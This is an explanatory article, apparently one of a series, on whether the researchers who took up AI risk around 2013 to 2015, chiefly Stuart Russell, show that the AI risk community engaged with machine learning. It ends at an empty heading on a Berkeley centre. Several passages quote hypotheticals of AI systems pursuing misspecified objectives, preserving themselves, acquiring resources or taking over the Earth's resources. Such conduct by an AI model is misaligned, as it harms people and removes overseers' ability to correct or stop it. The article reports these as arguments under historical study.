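# Machine learning researchers who took up AI risk around 2013 to 2015, and whether they show that the AI risk community engaged with their field

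## What is disputed about the researchers who took up AI risk between 2013 and 2015?

Between about 2013 and 2015, several scientists began working on, or speaking publicly about, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. The most senior was Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on AI. Among the younger ones, Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

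The dispute is over whether the AI risk community helped start safety research among the people who build AI, or whether it took up the subject earlier but had no part in starting that research. The community consists of a small number of people, most of them outside university AI departments, who had treated advanced AI as a possible catastrophe since about 2000, and the groups they set up before 2015. Its defenders cite the researchers who took up AI risk between 2013 and 2015 as proof that it engaged with machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. Critics answer that these researchers were outsiders who came to the subject independently, and that the community later counted them as its own.

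### The organisations in 2013

The oldest of the groups was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Their stated aim was to create a self-improving AI that was also "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for a very capable AI designed from the start to have good effects on people. From 2006 the institute put most of its effort into outreach, mainly an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on how to reason well. Over the winter of 2012–13, it sold the conference, handed its rationality training to a separate organisation and changed its name to MIRI. In April MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less outreach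 and concentrate on mathematical research.

MIRI was tiny. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, four in operations and one researcher, Yudkowsky, according to *2013 in Review* (2014), a self-assessment by its director, Luke Muehlhauser. The income listed in the review's fundraising part for the year from March 2013 adds up to roughly $1.66 million. Nearly a third of that was one gift of cryptocurrency from Jed McCaleb. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000, and grants brought in nothing. The total for 2014 in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) was $1,237,557.

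Much of MIRI's support came through LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in February 2009 with his own essays. MIRI described the forum as a key place for recruitment. When it asked nearly every donor of more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first encountered it, about 35 replied, and 21 of them named Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on its predecessor, the blog Overcoming Bias. Muehlhauser added that it was still very difficult to find donors among people without long exposure to these ideas and circles.

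The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It first worked on the ethics of human enhancement and on catastrophic risks of every kind. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving member, dates its turn towards AI to about 2011. By then, the AI chapter of a book Bostrom had begun in 2009 was growing too long for the book, and the chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on the technical side. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put FHI's 2013 budget at about $1 million, much the same as MIRI's.

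Two other organizations that appear in accounts of the period were new or not yet founded in 2013. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term money. Nine months later its acting manager, on part-time loan from FHI, reported in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that Tallinn's seed donation was paying for the centre's activities while it applied for grants. Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area in 2014. Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March, while the institute's own *Our history* gives May, the month of its launch event at MIT. Volunteers ran it at first.

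GiveWell was a somewhat different case, a charity evaluator co-led by Holden Karnofsky that mainly recommended charities serving the world's poor. It also ran GiveWell Labs, a newer project with the foundation Good Ventures that looked for other good uses of large sums. In its review of 2013, GiveWell reported six hires, a goal of committing substantial money to areas including global catastrophic risks, and a strong possibility that Labs would one day split off. Labs did split off, as Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky had doubts about MIRI, and in May 2012 he published on LessWrong his reasons for not recommending it to donors. Like many of MIRI's supporters, he was attached to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers.

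### Machine learning and the charge of neglect

A programmer using the older method to make a program tell cats from dogs writes down what distinguishes them. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of labelled photographs, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses match the labels. Deep learning does this with neural networks of many layers, each working on the output of the layer before. In autumn 2012, a deep network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, the best-known image recognition contest, by a wide margin, and deep learning came to dominate the field over the next few years.

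The AI risk community's critics charge that it spent more than a decade thinking about superintelligent machines in the terms of philosophy and logic while others developed the technology that would actually produce powerful AI. They say the community did not learn that technology, recruit the people working on it, or see it coming. Yet MIRI's new office, as Muehlhauser noted in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), was only two and a half blocks from the Berkeley campus where Russell taught.

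Most of the support for the charge comes from MIRI's research programme for 2013. One of its central problems was the "Löbian obstacle". Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acts only on what it can prove to be safe therefore could not approve replacing itself with a successor that reasons in the same way, because it would have to prove that the successor's proofs are trustworthy. Neither this problem nor another, on cooperation between programs that can read one another's code, involved training a program on data.

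MIRI held five research workshops that year for 35 researchers, whose backgrounds matched the problems. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three of the 35 held a faculty post. MIRI was trying to reach academics, but specifically mathematicians. In April 2013 it argued that a mathematician could take up a crisply stated problem without sharing the institute's worries, and it mentioned with some pride that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of its drafts within hours.

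Little had changed two years later. In August 2015, GiveWell observed that very few of the people working on AI risk had substantial expertise in machine learning, and that MIRI's work relied more on mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most machine learning does. This observation carries more weight than a hostile critic's would, because GiveWell by then thought the risks plausible enough to prepare for. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), an essay that urges people to bridge the gap, still describes the work of FHI and MIRI and the work of machine learning as two wildly different fields that share the label of AI.

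The complaint that the AI risk community did not engage with deep learning weakens the further back one goes, but the same complaint about machine learning as a whole does not. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history in Communications of the ACM, describes AI around 2013 as a varied field. Faith in the formerly dominant approaches had gone, new ideas had taken their place, and conference attendance had only recently recovered from a slump that followed its 1986 peak. Many professionals had not bet on neural networks either. Machine learning in general was not obscure, though. The open letter that FLI published in January 2015, which GiveWell quoted at length, linked AI's successes in speech recognition, image classification and translation to statistical methods that the field had been absorbing for about twenty years.

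MIRI's defenders reply that its researchers worked in logic, knowing that real systems would not reason that way, because a simplified setting let them attack one confusion at a time. They add that the institute thought neural networks would be hard to make safe and so looked for other designs. Critics respond that a safer design is of little use if nobody builds it, and that Yudkowsky had in any case been sceptical of what neural networks could do. The defence explains MIRI's choice of problems, but it does much less to explain why so few of the people involved knew machine learning. That scarcity is why the whole dispute now depends on a handful of researchers.

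### Two readings of the same people

On the engagement reading, these researchers show that the AI risk community did engage with their field. By 2015 people with real expertise shared the worry, and the community had been in contact with several of them for years. Christiano attended MIRI's workshops. Steinhardt and Amodei met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky in October 2013 to debate the institute's strategy, and MIRI afterwards published a 62-page transcript with a summary that set their objections beside Yudkowsky's answers. An institute with no interest in outside opinion would hardly have done this. The outreach instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* also lists talks that year at Stanford, Oxford and Facebook. FHI had gone further, and earlier. Its January 2011 conference on machine intelligence, held well before the ImageNet result, included a talk by Demis Hassabis of the newly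 founded DeepMind, later one of the leading laboratories in deep learning.

On the outsider reading, the same record is less flattering. Russell already had a long career in AI and could see the problem from inside the field. By MIRI's own summary, the October meeting produced a list of disagreements, several of them on questions as basic as whether statistical methods could be made reliable enough to trust. Researchers who told MIRI it was mistaken are weak evidence of its good judgement. Critics add that the two histories were merged only later, once machine learning had become the dominant approach and its practitioners had become prestigious. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, for instance, has a single row headed "Mainstreaming of AI safety" that covers 2013 to 2022 and includes MIRI's change of name, Bostrom's book and the founding of OpenAI, as if they were stages of one movement.

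Hardly anyone disputes the events themselves. The quarrel is over the direction in which influence ran, and over who counts as belonging to what.

### Whom "the community" includes

In its narrow sense, "the AI risk community" means MIRI and LessWrong, which shared a founder, readers, recruits and donors. The broad sense also includes FHI, CSER, FLI and the part of effective altruism that made AI risk a priority. These groups had ties at the time. Tallinn gave money to MIRI and co-founded both CSER and FLI, FHI lent CSER its first manager, and Sandberg traces LessWrong back to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI helped start in 2006.

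Whether the AI risk community engaged with AI researchers can depend on who counts as "the community". MIRI cut its outreach to AI researchers in 2013, partly because FHI and CSER had begun to do the same work with the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge behind them. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute would leave most outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI, Russell and others. He also reported that AI researchers had started to ask for a technical agenda, and credited this to the three institutes' outreach and to Russell's conversations at conferences. Someone who means MIRI by "the community" will conclude that it withdrew from the conversation at about the time it got going, while someone who means the wider group will see a sensible division of labour. Russell complicates both readings, because it is unclear whether Muehlhauser saw him as a member of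 the community or as an outside ally.

The October 2013 meeting is even more awkward to interpret. MIRI introduced Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei as "three additional members of the effective altruism community". If the AI risk community is defined narrowly, they were outsiders, two of them scientists, and the meeting is evidence that MIRI listened to people who knew statistics and machine learning. If it is defined broadly, they were already members, and the meeting shows very little about engagement with a separate field. Defenders need the three to be outsiders to cite them as proof of engagement, but insiders to claim credit for their later work. Critics have the opposite problem, because the claim that MIRI kept to itself is hard to sustain if the three were outsiders.

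Effective altruism also covers causes other than AI, and a person could belong to the movement in 2013 while focusing entirely on malaria. A commenter on *The 2014 survey of effective altruists results* recalled the movement's four usual focus areas as poverty, animals, the far future (including AI) and promoting good giving. Poverty came out ahead in the survey.

### Four tests

"Engaged with" and "one of ours" can each mean several things, so it helps to split the question into four that can be answered from dated records, and to answer all four for each researcher.

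Prior membership means that a person belonged to the community before working in machine learning. This has to be shown by dated evidence, such as forum posts, workshop attendance, a job or a grant. Agreement with the community's views is not enough, because people can hold those views without having heard of the community.

The AI risk community influenced a researcher if its arguments changed their mind, and contact alone does not establish this. The best evidence is the researcher's own account from near the time, especially one that names the argument or book and describes what they thought before. Recollections from ten years later are weaker evidence, since by then the researcher may have reason to feel closer to or further from the community than they did at the time.

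The AI risk community passes the change of course test if, after a researcher gave it advice, its own research moved in the direction advised. This is fairly easy to check for MIRI, which published plans in April 2013 and June 2014 and an overview of its technical agenda later in 2014. An organisation that listened to the advice but carried on as before does not pass, even if it had good reasons.

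Whether the AI risk community gets credit for a researcher depends on who claimed that person as part of the community, and when. A claim made in 2013, when Steinhardt was an unknown doctoral student, differs from one made after he and the others had become prominent. Sometimes the claim comes only from a journalist or historian outside the community.

### Two invented cases

The following two people are hypothetical. The first is a student who finds LessWrong in 2009, at nineteen, and posts there most weeks. The essays convince her that AI will matter more than anything else she could work on, so in 2012 she starts a doctorate in machine learning. In 2014 she tells MIRI that it should study systems that learn from data. The institute thanks her and continues its work on logic.

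She was clearly a member of the community before she became a machine learning researcher. The forum also influenced her, though perhaps this test is too easy to pass, because the forum formed her opinions before she had any professional judgement for it to change. It did not make her change course. The community claimed her from the start and was entitled to. She will look like evidence that machine learning came round to the community's view in any list of machine learning researchers who worry about AI, but she is not, because she went from the forum into the field. Her case still counts for something, since a defender may fairly say that a community that sends its members to learn a subject has not ignored it.

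The other is a professor who has spent twenty years on automatic control, the design of systems that steer chemical plants and aircraft. He has often seen a controller do well on the cost function its engineers wrote without producing the result they wanted, for example by saving fuel in a way that damages a valve the function left out. In a 2007 lecture, he says that a much more capable machine with the same flaw could be a disaster. He has read nothing by Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In 2014 he accepts an invitation to join the advisory board of an institute concerned with AI risk, and the institute lists him on its website.

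The professor fails the tests of prior membership and influence because his 2007 lecture shows that he had the idea seven years before 2014, when the institute is credited with it. Without a record of that lecture, a board seat followed by public statements would look very much like persuasion. The test of change of course is still open. He would pass it if the institute began to fund work on badly specified objectives at his urging, but he would then have taught the community something without having learned from it.

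The two cases give different results because the tests concern different parties at different times. Membership depends on the person's past, influence on what moved them, change of course on what the organisation did next, and credit on what somebody said, possibly much later. The result of one test therefore doesn't settle the others. Defenders and critics also talk past each other because the two researchers are evidence for different claims. The professor reached the same worry without the community's help, so he is poor evidence of its reach but fairly good evidence that it was right. The reverse is true of the student. A writer who moves from "experts agree with us" to "we persuaded the experts" needs a different person to support each claim.

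Small changes to these cases change the results. If the student were an effective altruist who gave to malaria charities and never opened the forum, she would not count as a prior member in the narrow sense, and in the broad sense her case would depend on whether her part of the movement cared about AI. If the professor were on CSER's board, MIRI could claim him only if the institutes were counted together. If he had laughed at the whole idea until he read *Superintelligence* in 2014, he would count as influenced by the community but still not as a prior member. The engagement reading depends most on finding real people like him in this last case, established outsiders whose minds were changed by the community's arguments.

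## How did Stuart Russell come to take AI risk seriously?

Russell is the most important case for the view that the AI risk community engaged with machine learning researchers. Nobody disputes that he was an insider, so if the community changed his mind, its arguments reached the top of the field. He has explained several times how he came to take AI risk seriously, and we can check those recollections against dated evidence of what he wrote and did from 1995 onwards.

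Russell started programming as a schoolboy in London. He recalled in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), that a computer science course at a nearby college got him out of compulsory rugby, and that one of his projects there was a program that taught itself noughts and crosses. He studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and became a professor at Berkeley. His doctoral research concerned rational decision-making, in which a machine picks the action that will best achieve its goal. Doing this perfectly is impossible, because the machine would have to think through the entire future before every move, and Russell spent much of his career on how machines and people manage with less thinking. That work dealt with how well a machine pursues its goal, and he later took up the separate problem of whether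 the goal is the right one.

### The question in the 1995 textbook

Russell says a novel first prompted his concern about AI risk. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling advanced AI, he recalls reading David Lodge's *Small World* when he had just moved to Berkeley. In one scene, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. They are flustered because they have been thinking only about winning the argument. It occurred to Russell that one could ask the leading figures in AI something similar. Their goal had always been a machine at least as intelligent as a person, and they had given little or no thought to what would happen if they built one.

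A few years later he and Peter Norvig began writing *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell dates the first edition to 1995, and Quanta Magazine dates it to 1994. Its final section was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell says the section raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion. He told Quanta that he had included it because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about the matter much, probably because success was too far away.

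The section's date means that nobody in the narrow community can have prompted it. Yudkowsky was fifteen for most of 1995, and his earliest writing on the subject listed in Timelines is the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity", from November 1996. MIRI was founded in 2000.

The British mathematician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that it would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it stayed docile enough to be kept under control. This argument came from within computing and was available to both Russell and the AI risk community.

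Asking the question also doesn't show that Russell was worried. He raised it with colleagues at least once more that decade, at a workshop he ran in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture". He got the impression that most people in the field had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances in AI. There is no dated evidence that he pursued the subject between that workshop and the third edition of the textbook, more than ten years later.

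### What the third edition took from the community

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook was the first to mention Friendly AI and to cite Yudkowsky. Timelines dates it to 11 December 2009, while Russell gives 2010. In the opening chapter, Russell and Norvig say that guaranteeing "that what we create is really Friendly AI" is a concern, citing 2008 papers by Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the relevant passages at length.

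They return to the subject in chapter 26, in a section on the ethics and risks of AI that discusses six risks. Five of them (lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of being unique, misuse, and a loss of accountability) get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages.

Russell and Norvig describe three ways an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. First, it may misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system, for example, might detect an attack that is not happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions. Second, its utility function, the formula whose score it tries to maximise, may be wrong. A system designed to minimise human suffering might get rid of humans as soon as possible, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Third, a system that learns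 may turn into something its designers did not intend. Russell and Norvig consider this risk the most serious and the only one unique to AI, and they quote Good and cite Yudkowsky when discussing it.

They report Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while accepting that their design may be flawed and that the machine will keep changing. They then describe the task as mechanism design, the part of economics concerned with writing rules that lead separate parties to a good result, and call for checks and balances. They argue against a fixed utility function because human views change. A super-powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to restore slavery. They argue that a machine that revises its own values is no safer, because it might notice that humans think it acceptable to kill insects partly because insect brains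 are primitive, and conclude that it may kill humans for the same reason.

They borrow Omohundro's idea that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. They add a similar suggestion from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program built to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

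The standard textbook therefore discussed the community's work four years before the period in dispute. In *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, MIRI noted with satisfaction that 1,200 universities used the book. Yudkowsky's paper had appeared in a volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, so the citation connects Russell's book with both MIRI and FHI, at least nominally. At least one of Russell and Norvig had read enough of this literature to summarise it, and both thought it suitable for undergraduates.

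It is harder to show that Yudkowsky influenced Russell. Textbook authors cite many positions they do not hold, and nothing in the passage shows which of the book's two authors had read Yudkowsky. The summary also does not follow his paper closely. The discussion of mechanism design and checks and balances seems to be Russell and Norvig's own, and one forum reader who knew the paper suspected that they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him.

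Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that by the third edition, in 2010, many people had "finally begun to consider" that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". This supports critics who describe the AI risk community as outsiders, and Russell is the most eminent witness they could cite. It also supports the community's defenders, because it implies that the outsiders took the danger seriously before most of the profession did. The word "finally" suggests that Russell placed himself ahead of both groups, and he was ahead in asking about the consequences of superhuman AI, though less clearly in concluding that they might be bad.

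### Convinced by 2013

Russell writes that by 2013 he had become convinced that AI risk belonged in the mainstream of AI and was "possibly the most important question facing humanity". The influence test concerns this change of mind, but he names no person, book or meeting as its cause.

The reasons Russell gave nearer the time concern the technology. In February 2014 he told GiveWell that the case for putting off the question was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because progress in many parts of AI had sped up, the design of autonomous systems had advanced, and the commercial rewards for better AI had become immense. In *Human Compatible* he says deep learning's dramatic advances in speech, vision and translation began around 2011. That timing fits, since we would expect a researcher who had set the question aside because success looked remote to take it up again when success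 looked closer, whatever anyone at MIRI was writing.

He first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. The audience consisted mostly of retired people without scientific training, so he kept the talk free of technicalities. After explaining what AI was, he offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

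1. Everyone dies, from an asteroid, a climate catastrophe, a pandemic or the like.
2. Medicine defeats ageing and everyone lives forever.
3. People invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe.
4. A superior alien civilisation visits.
5. People invent superintelligent AI.

Russell chose the fifth, superintelligent AI, because he thought it would help to prevent the first and achieve the second and third, if they were possible at all. He compared it with the fourth. If a superior civilisation sent word that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, he said, there would be pandemonium, but the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming. He ended by calling success in AI the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last". The phrase recalls Good's "last invention", which Russell and Norvig had quoted in their textbook.

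The talk took place a month after Steinhardt and Amodei debated strategy with MIRI in Berkeley, but Russell was on sabbatical in Paris at the time. According to Porchlight Books' *About Stuart Russell*, he held a visiting chair there, the Chaire Blaise Pascal, from 2012 to 2014. In the best-known anecdote about him, which comes from these years, he was riding the Metro and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, a choral piece, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience, and that a machine does not know what makes that experience good. On that view, designers should stop giving a machine a fixed objective and build one that is permanently uncertain about what people want and has to keep finding out.

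Sources disagree about when this happened. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article based on a conversation with Russell in autumn 2022, places it on a winter evening in 2014, on the way to a choir rehearsal. *Will AI rule the world?*, de Quetteville's Daily Telegraph interview with Russell, which discusses *Human Compatible*, says it happened "nearly 10 years ago". Counting back from the book's publication in 2019 gives about 2010, before the Paris chair began. Early 2014 is most likely, because it falls within his stay in Paris, which had not ended by April of that year, and because the article gives a specific year while the interview gives only a round number. Russell also told de Quetteville that he "tucked it away", which would suit an earlier date slightly better.

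The date of the Metro ride mainly affects the order of events. If it was in early 2014, Russell was already convinced of the danger and had lectured on it, and he thought of a remedy on the train. Whatever the date, the story is not evidence about who persuaded him. It includes no one from the AI risk community, and nobody seems to have written it down until years later, when Russell was promoting the approach it explains.

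### Joining the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Russell's first formal tie to any of the community's organisations was a seat on the advisory board of CSER in Cambridge, where he was to advise researchers on the safe development of advanced AI. CSER announced his appointment together with that of the moral philosopher Peter Singer, whom it described as a leading figure in effective altruism. The announcement is undated, but *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), an interview published in Science that July, says he joined "last year", meaning 2014. GiveWell's notes of a conversation with him on 28 February 2014 already list him as a member of the board.

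If both are right, he joined in January or February 2014. That could be slightly off, because GiveWell may have added his affiliations when it wrote up the notes rather than on the day. He had joined by 6 May, the date of a notice from the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014). In any case, he joined after the Dulwich talk and after the year by which he says he was convinced.

So Russell was not already a member of the AI risk community when he came to take the risk seriously. He had been a professor for more than 25 years when he first joined any of its organizations. His seat on CSER's board did not make him a member in the narrow sense, because CSER was neither MIRI nor LessWrong. In the broad sense he became a member in 2014, as an adviser whose views were already settled. It is therefore misleading to cite his statements after that date as the verdict of an independent expert.

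### The conversation of 28 February 2014

The fullest early record of Russell's views is GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Steinhardt and Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, spoke with him. GiveWell compiled the notes as an overview of Russell's main points, so the wording is largely GiveWell's. But the notes date from within months of his first public talk, which makes them better evidence than anything he said after 2016.

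Russell expected powerful AI to have large effects that were probably positive on balance, but he was quite uncertain about both their size and their direction. He thought AI would probably follow a similar course to nuclear weapons, with a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, and regulation that might struggle to keep up. He was also concerned about nearer dangers. Military drones required a human operator to authorise strikes, but a modest change to existing designs would allow an operator to send one to find and kill targets by itself. He still thought a treaty to limit such weapons was possible, because military thinkers were divided about their value.

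The core of Russell's technical worry was that nobody knows how to write down a utility function that would lead a machine to make only acceptable decisions. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a reward signal, doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody must still define when the machine receives its reward, and that definition can be wrong in the same way. Russell said that Bostrom's "paperclip argument" applied to both methods. In that argument, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, with no malice towards anyone. The only ready model for teaching an intelligent system to behave sensibly among people was child-rearing, and he considered it very much an open question whether any of its principles would carry over.

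He distinguished machines that act from machines that only prove theorems. A super-intelligent theorem-prover would be dangerous mainly because of how people used its results, so the main problem would be who may own one. It might even help with safety by checking whether the design for an acting machine was safe. He added that experts disagreed about whether anyone could define "safe" precisely enough.

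#### His colleagues

Russell described a profession that avoided the subject. A few years before, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, had convened a panel on the risks, which mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. Earlier workshops on human-level AI had considered whether it was feasible but not how widely its consequences might vary.

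He gave several explanations for why AI researchers had been slow to take the risk seriously. For years the idea that advanced machines might harm society had belonged to science fiction and to "a fringe part of the AI community (usually lacking strong technical credentials)", so some researchers still did not consider it fully serious. Others saw talk of risk as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Most had pressing work, and long-term risk would take time away from it. The field was also large and fragmented, with no single international body to set ethical guidelines. The underlying intellectual difficulty was that researchers had no framework for studying the question rigorously.

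Russell thought his colleagues were wrong about the trade-off. He believed that the benefits of advanced AI were enormous and that reckless deployment would forfeit all of them, because society would tolerate such a technology only if it seemed safe, as with nuclear power. He was less patient in a later interview with the writer Martin Ford, published as *Chapter 3. Stuart J. Russell* in the collection *Architects of Intelligence*. He said he had collected between 25 and 30 distinct arguments for ignoring the problem, none of which made sense, and he attributed many of them to a defensive reflex.

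#### MIRI

The notes do not mention MIRI. Among those who had given the risks any organised attention, Russell named the association's panel, an Air Force programme on testing autonomous systems, and the Artificial General Intelligence Society, a small group aiming at human-level AI, which in his view dealt with risk "only in broad brushstrokes". He singled out CSER for trying to move the subject from abstract theorising to technical inquiry, though he added that it was at an early stage. Asked whom else GiveWell should consult, he suggested Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Bart Selman of Cornell, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and Bostrom. The first three were AI researchers, but Bostrom came from FHI, so Russell did think the broad community had something to offer.

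Russell may well have counted MIRI among the "fringe" with weak credentials, but the notes do not settle this. His remark covers many years and names no one, and plenty of enthusiasts for thinking machines had no connection with Yudkowsky. The notes do not mention MIRI, and there is more than one possible explanation for that. GiveWell had already investigated MIRI and published its doubts in 2012, and Steinhardt had spent part of the previous October arguing with its staff, so neither interviewer needed Russell to tell them that it existed. They may not have asked about it, or they may have left out his answer. The least likely explanation, given his textbook, is that Russell did not know of MIRI.

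Even so, Russell's interests were close to those of MIRI, which he did not mention. He was interested in proving that a machine's design is safe, which was also the aim of MIRI's logical work that year. Yet he spoke of a technical framework for the subject as if it did not yet exist. He proposed bringing about a dozen researchers together for a retreat of one or two weeks, allowing a few years for them to publish a framework and some useful results, and then approaching government science funders, who were unlikely to fund the work before then. Whatever he knew of MIRI's workshops, he evidently did not think they had produced such a framework.

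### Going public

The episode that made Russell a public figure in the debate began in April 2014, when National Public Radio called him at a conference in Iceland to ask for an interview about *Transcendence*, a Hollywood thriller about superintelligent AI. He had not seen it, so he went to a cinema when he stopped in Boston for a Defense Department meeting on his way home. In the film, Johnny Depp plays a Berkeley professor of AI who is shot by an assassin sent by activists afraid of superintelligent machines. Russell found himself shrinking down in his seat as he watched.

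On 19 April, Russell and three physicists, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking, reviewed the film in the Huffington Post. Russell told Ford that the review's real message was that people could lose control of their future to machines they had built. Ford remarked that Russell was the only computer scientist among the four. Russell writes that from then on he was "publicly committed" to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

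By then Russell was working with people who had ties to the AI risk community. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy pointed out when it publicised the article, and Tegmark was a founder of FLI, which was about to launch. A critic could fairly call the article a product of that community. But its most quoted sentence, about the biggest event in human history, came from the talk Russell had given in Dulwich the previous November, so in this instance the community's board members took their words from the AI professor.

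His most careful statement of the year was "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short essay he contributed to an Edge.org discussion in November. The title refers to Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In a passage that CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) highlighted, Russell wrote that a persuasive argument for a more than negligible chance of disaster was enough to justify concern about AI, even without proof.

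He then dismissed arguments that only extrapolate from faster computer chips and those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He complained that other contributors had replied to these and ignored "the more substantial arguments proposed by Omohundro, Bostrom, and others". The concern was simply that machines would become very good at making decisions. A decision counts as good if it scores well on the utility function, and that function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He added Omohundro's point that any sufficiently capable system will act to preserve itself and acquire resources, because it needs both to finish its task.

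Russell added an argument from the mathematics of optimisation. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalise this. Suppose a machine divides ten units of water between a farm and a village to maximise the harvest. If every extra unit improves the harvest, the best solution gives the farm all ten and the village none. The objective leaves out the village's needs, so this can happen without any hostility from the machine. Russell wrote that this is the old story of King Midas, in which you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want.

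Russell concluded that his own field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and should treat this as an ordinary part of the job, just as nuclear fusion research includes containment. He did not want regulation of basic research. In January 2015 he drafted FLI's open letter calling for this kind of research and was the first to sign it. A year later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the agenda in more detail. By then, one of his co-authors was at FHI and the other at FLI.

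### Did the community's arguments change his mind?

Russell raised the question five years before MIRI existed, and his textbook cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro in 2009. He was using Bostrom's paperclip argument in February 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out, so he did not get it from that book. That November he singled out Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments as the ones that deserved an answer. In the spring of 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that "the community has gradually refined its arguments" over the last few years, and that the most convincing one concerned value alignment. He did not specify which community he meant, but he illustrated the argument with Bostrom's paperclips.

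It is an inference that these authors turned an open question into a conviction for Russell between 2010 and 2013. He gives the before and after that the influence test requires, and he names arguments, but he never says that reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky convinced him. When he explained why the matter had become urgent, he cited progress and money.

One sign that the AI risk community's writing affected what Russell worried about is a shift in his emphasis. In their 2009 textbook, he and Norvig ranked a learning system that drifts from its purpose as the most serious danger, and a badly chosen utility function was the second item in a list. By 2015 he found the badly chosen utility function the most convincing reason for concern, and he illustrated it with Bostrom's example. The comparison is imperfect, because the textbook had two authors and the most serious danger need not be the best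 argued. Still, he had moved towards the argument that Bostrom and Omohundro had been pressing, and he credited them for it. He already had the framework for that argument, since the textbook describes, in the ordinary vocabulary of his field, a machine that ends suffering by ending humanity.

Russell's case is at most partial evidence that the AI risk community engaged with his field. The community's writers, mostly Bostrom, at Oxford, and Omohundro, seem to have helped him state the danger. But they did not draw his attention to it, and they were probably not the main reason he came to believe in it. The evidence that MIRI in particular contributed is little more than a citation and a paragraph of summary from 2009.

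We can only guess whether Russell dealt directly with MIRI before 2014. No dated document from before that year records a meeting, a letter or a workshop visit, although the institute was near his department and his textbook described its founder's ideas. He was in Paris for part of 2012 to 2014, when MIRI turned to research and began inviting academics. By June 2014 Muehlhauser was counting on Russell to carry on outreach to AI researchers, so MIRI knew what he was doing by then. Earlier contact is quite possible, but a defender of the AI risk community who claims it would need to document it.

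### Money for a centre at Berkeley

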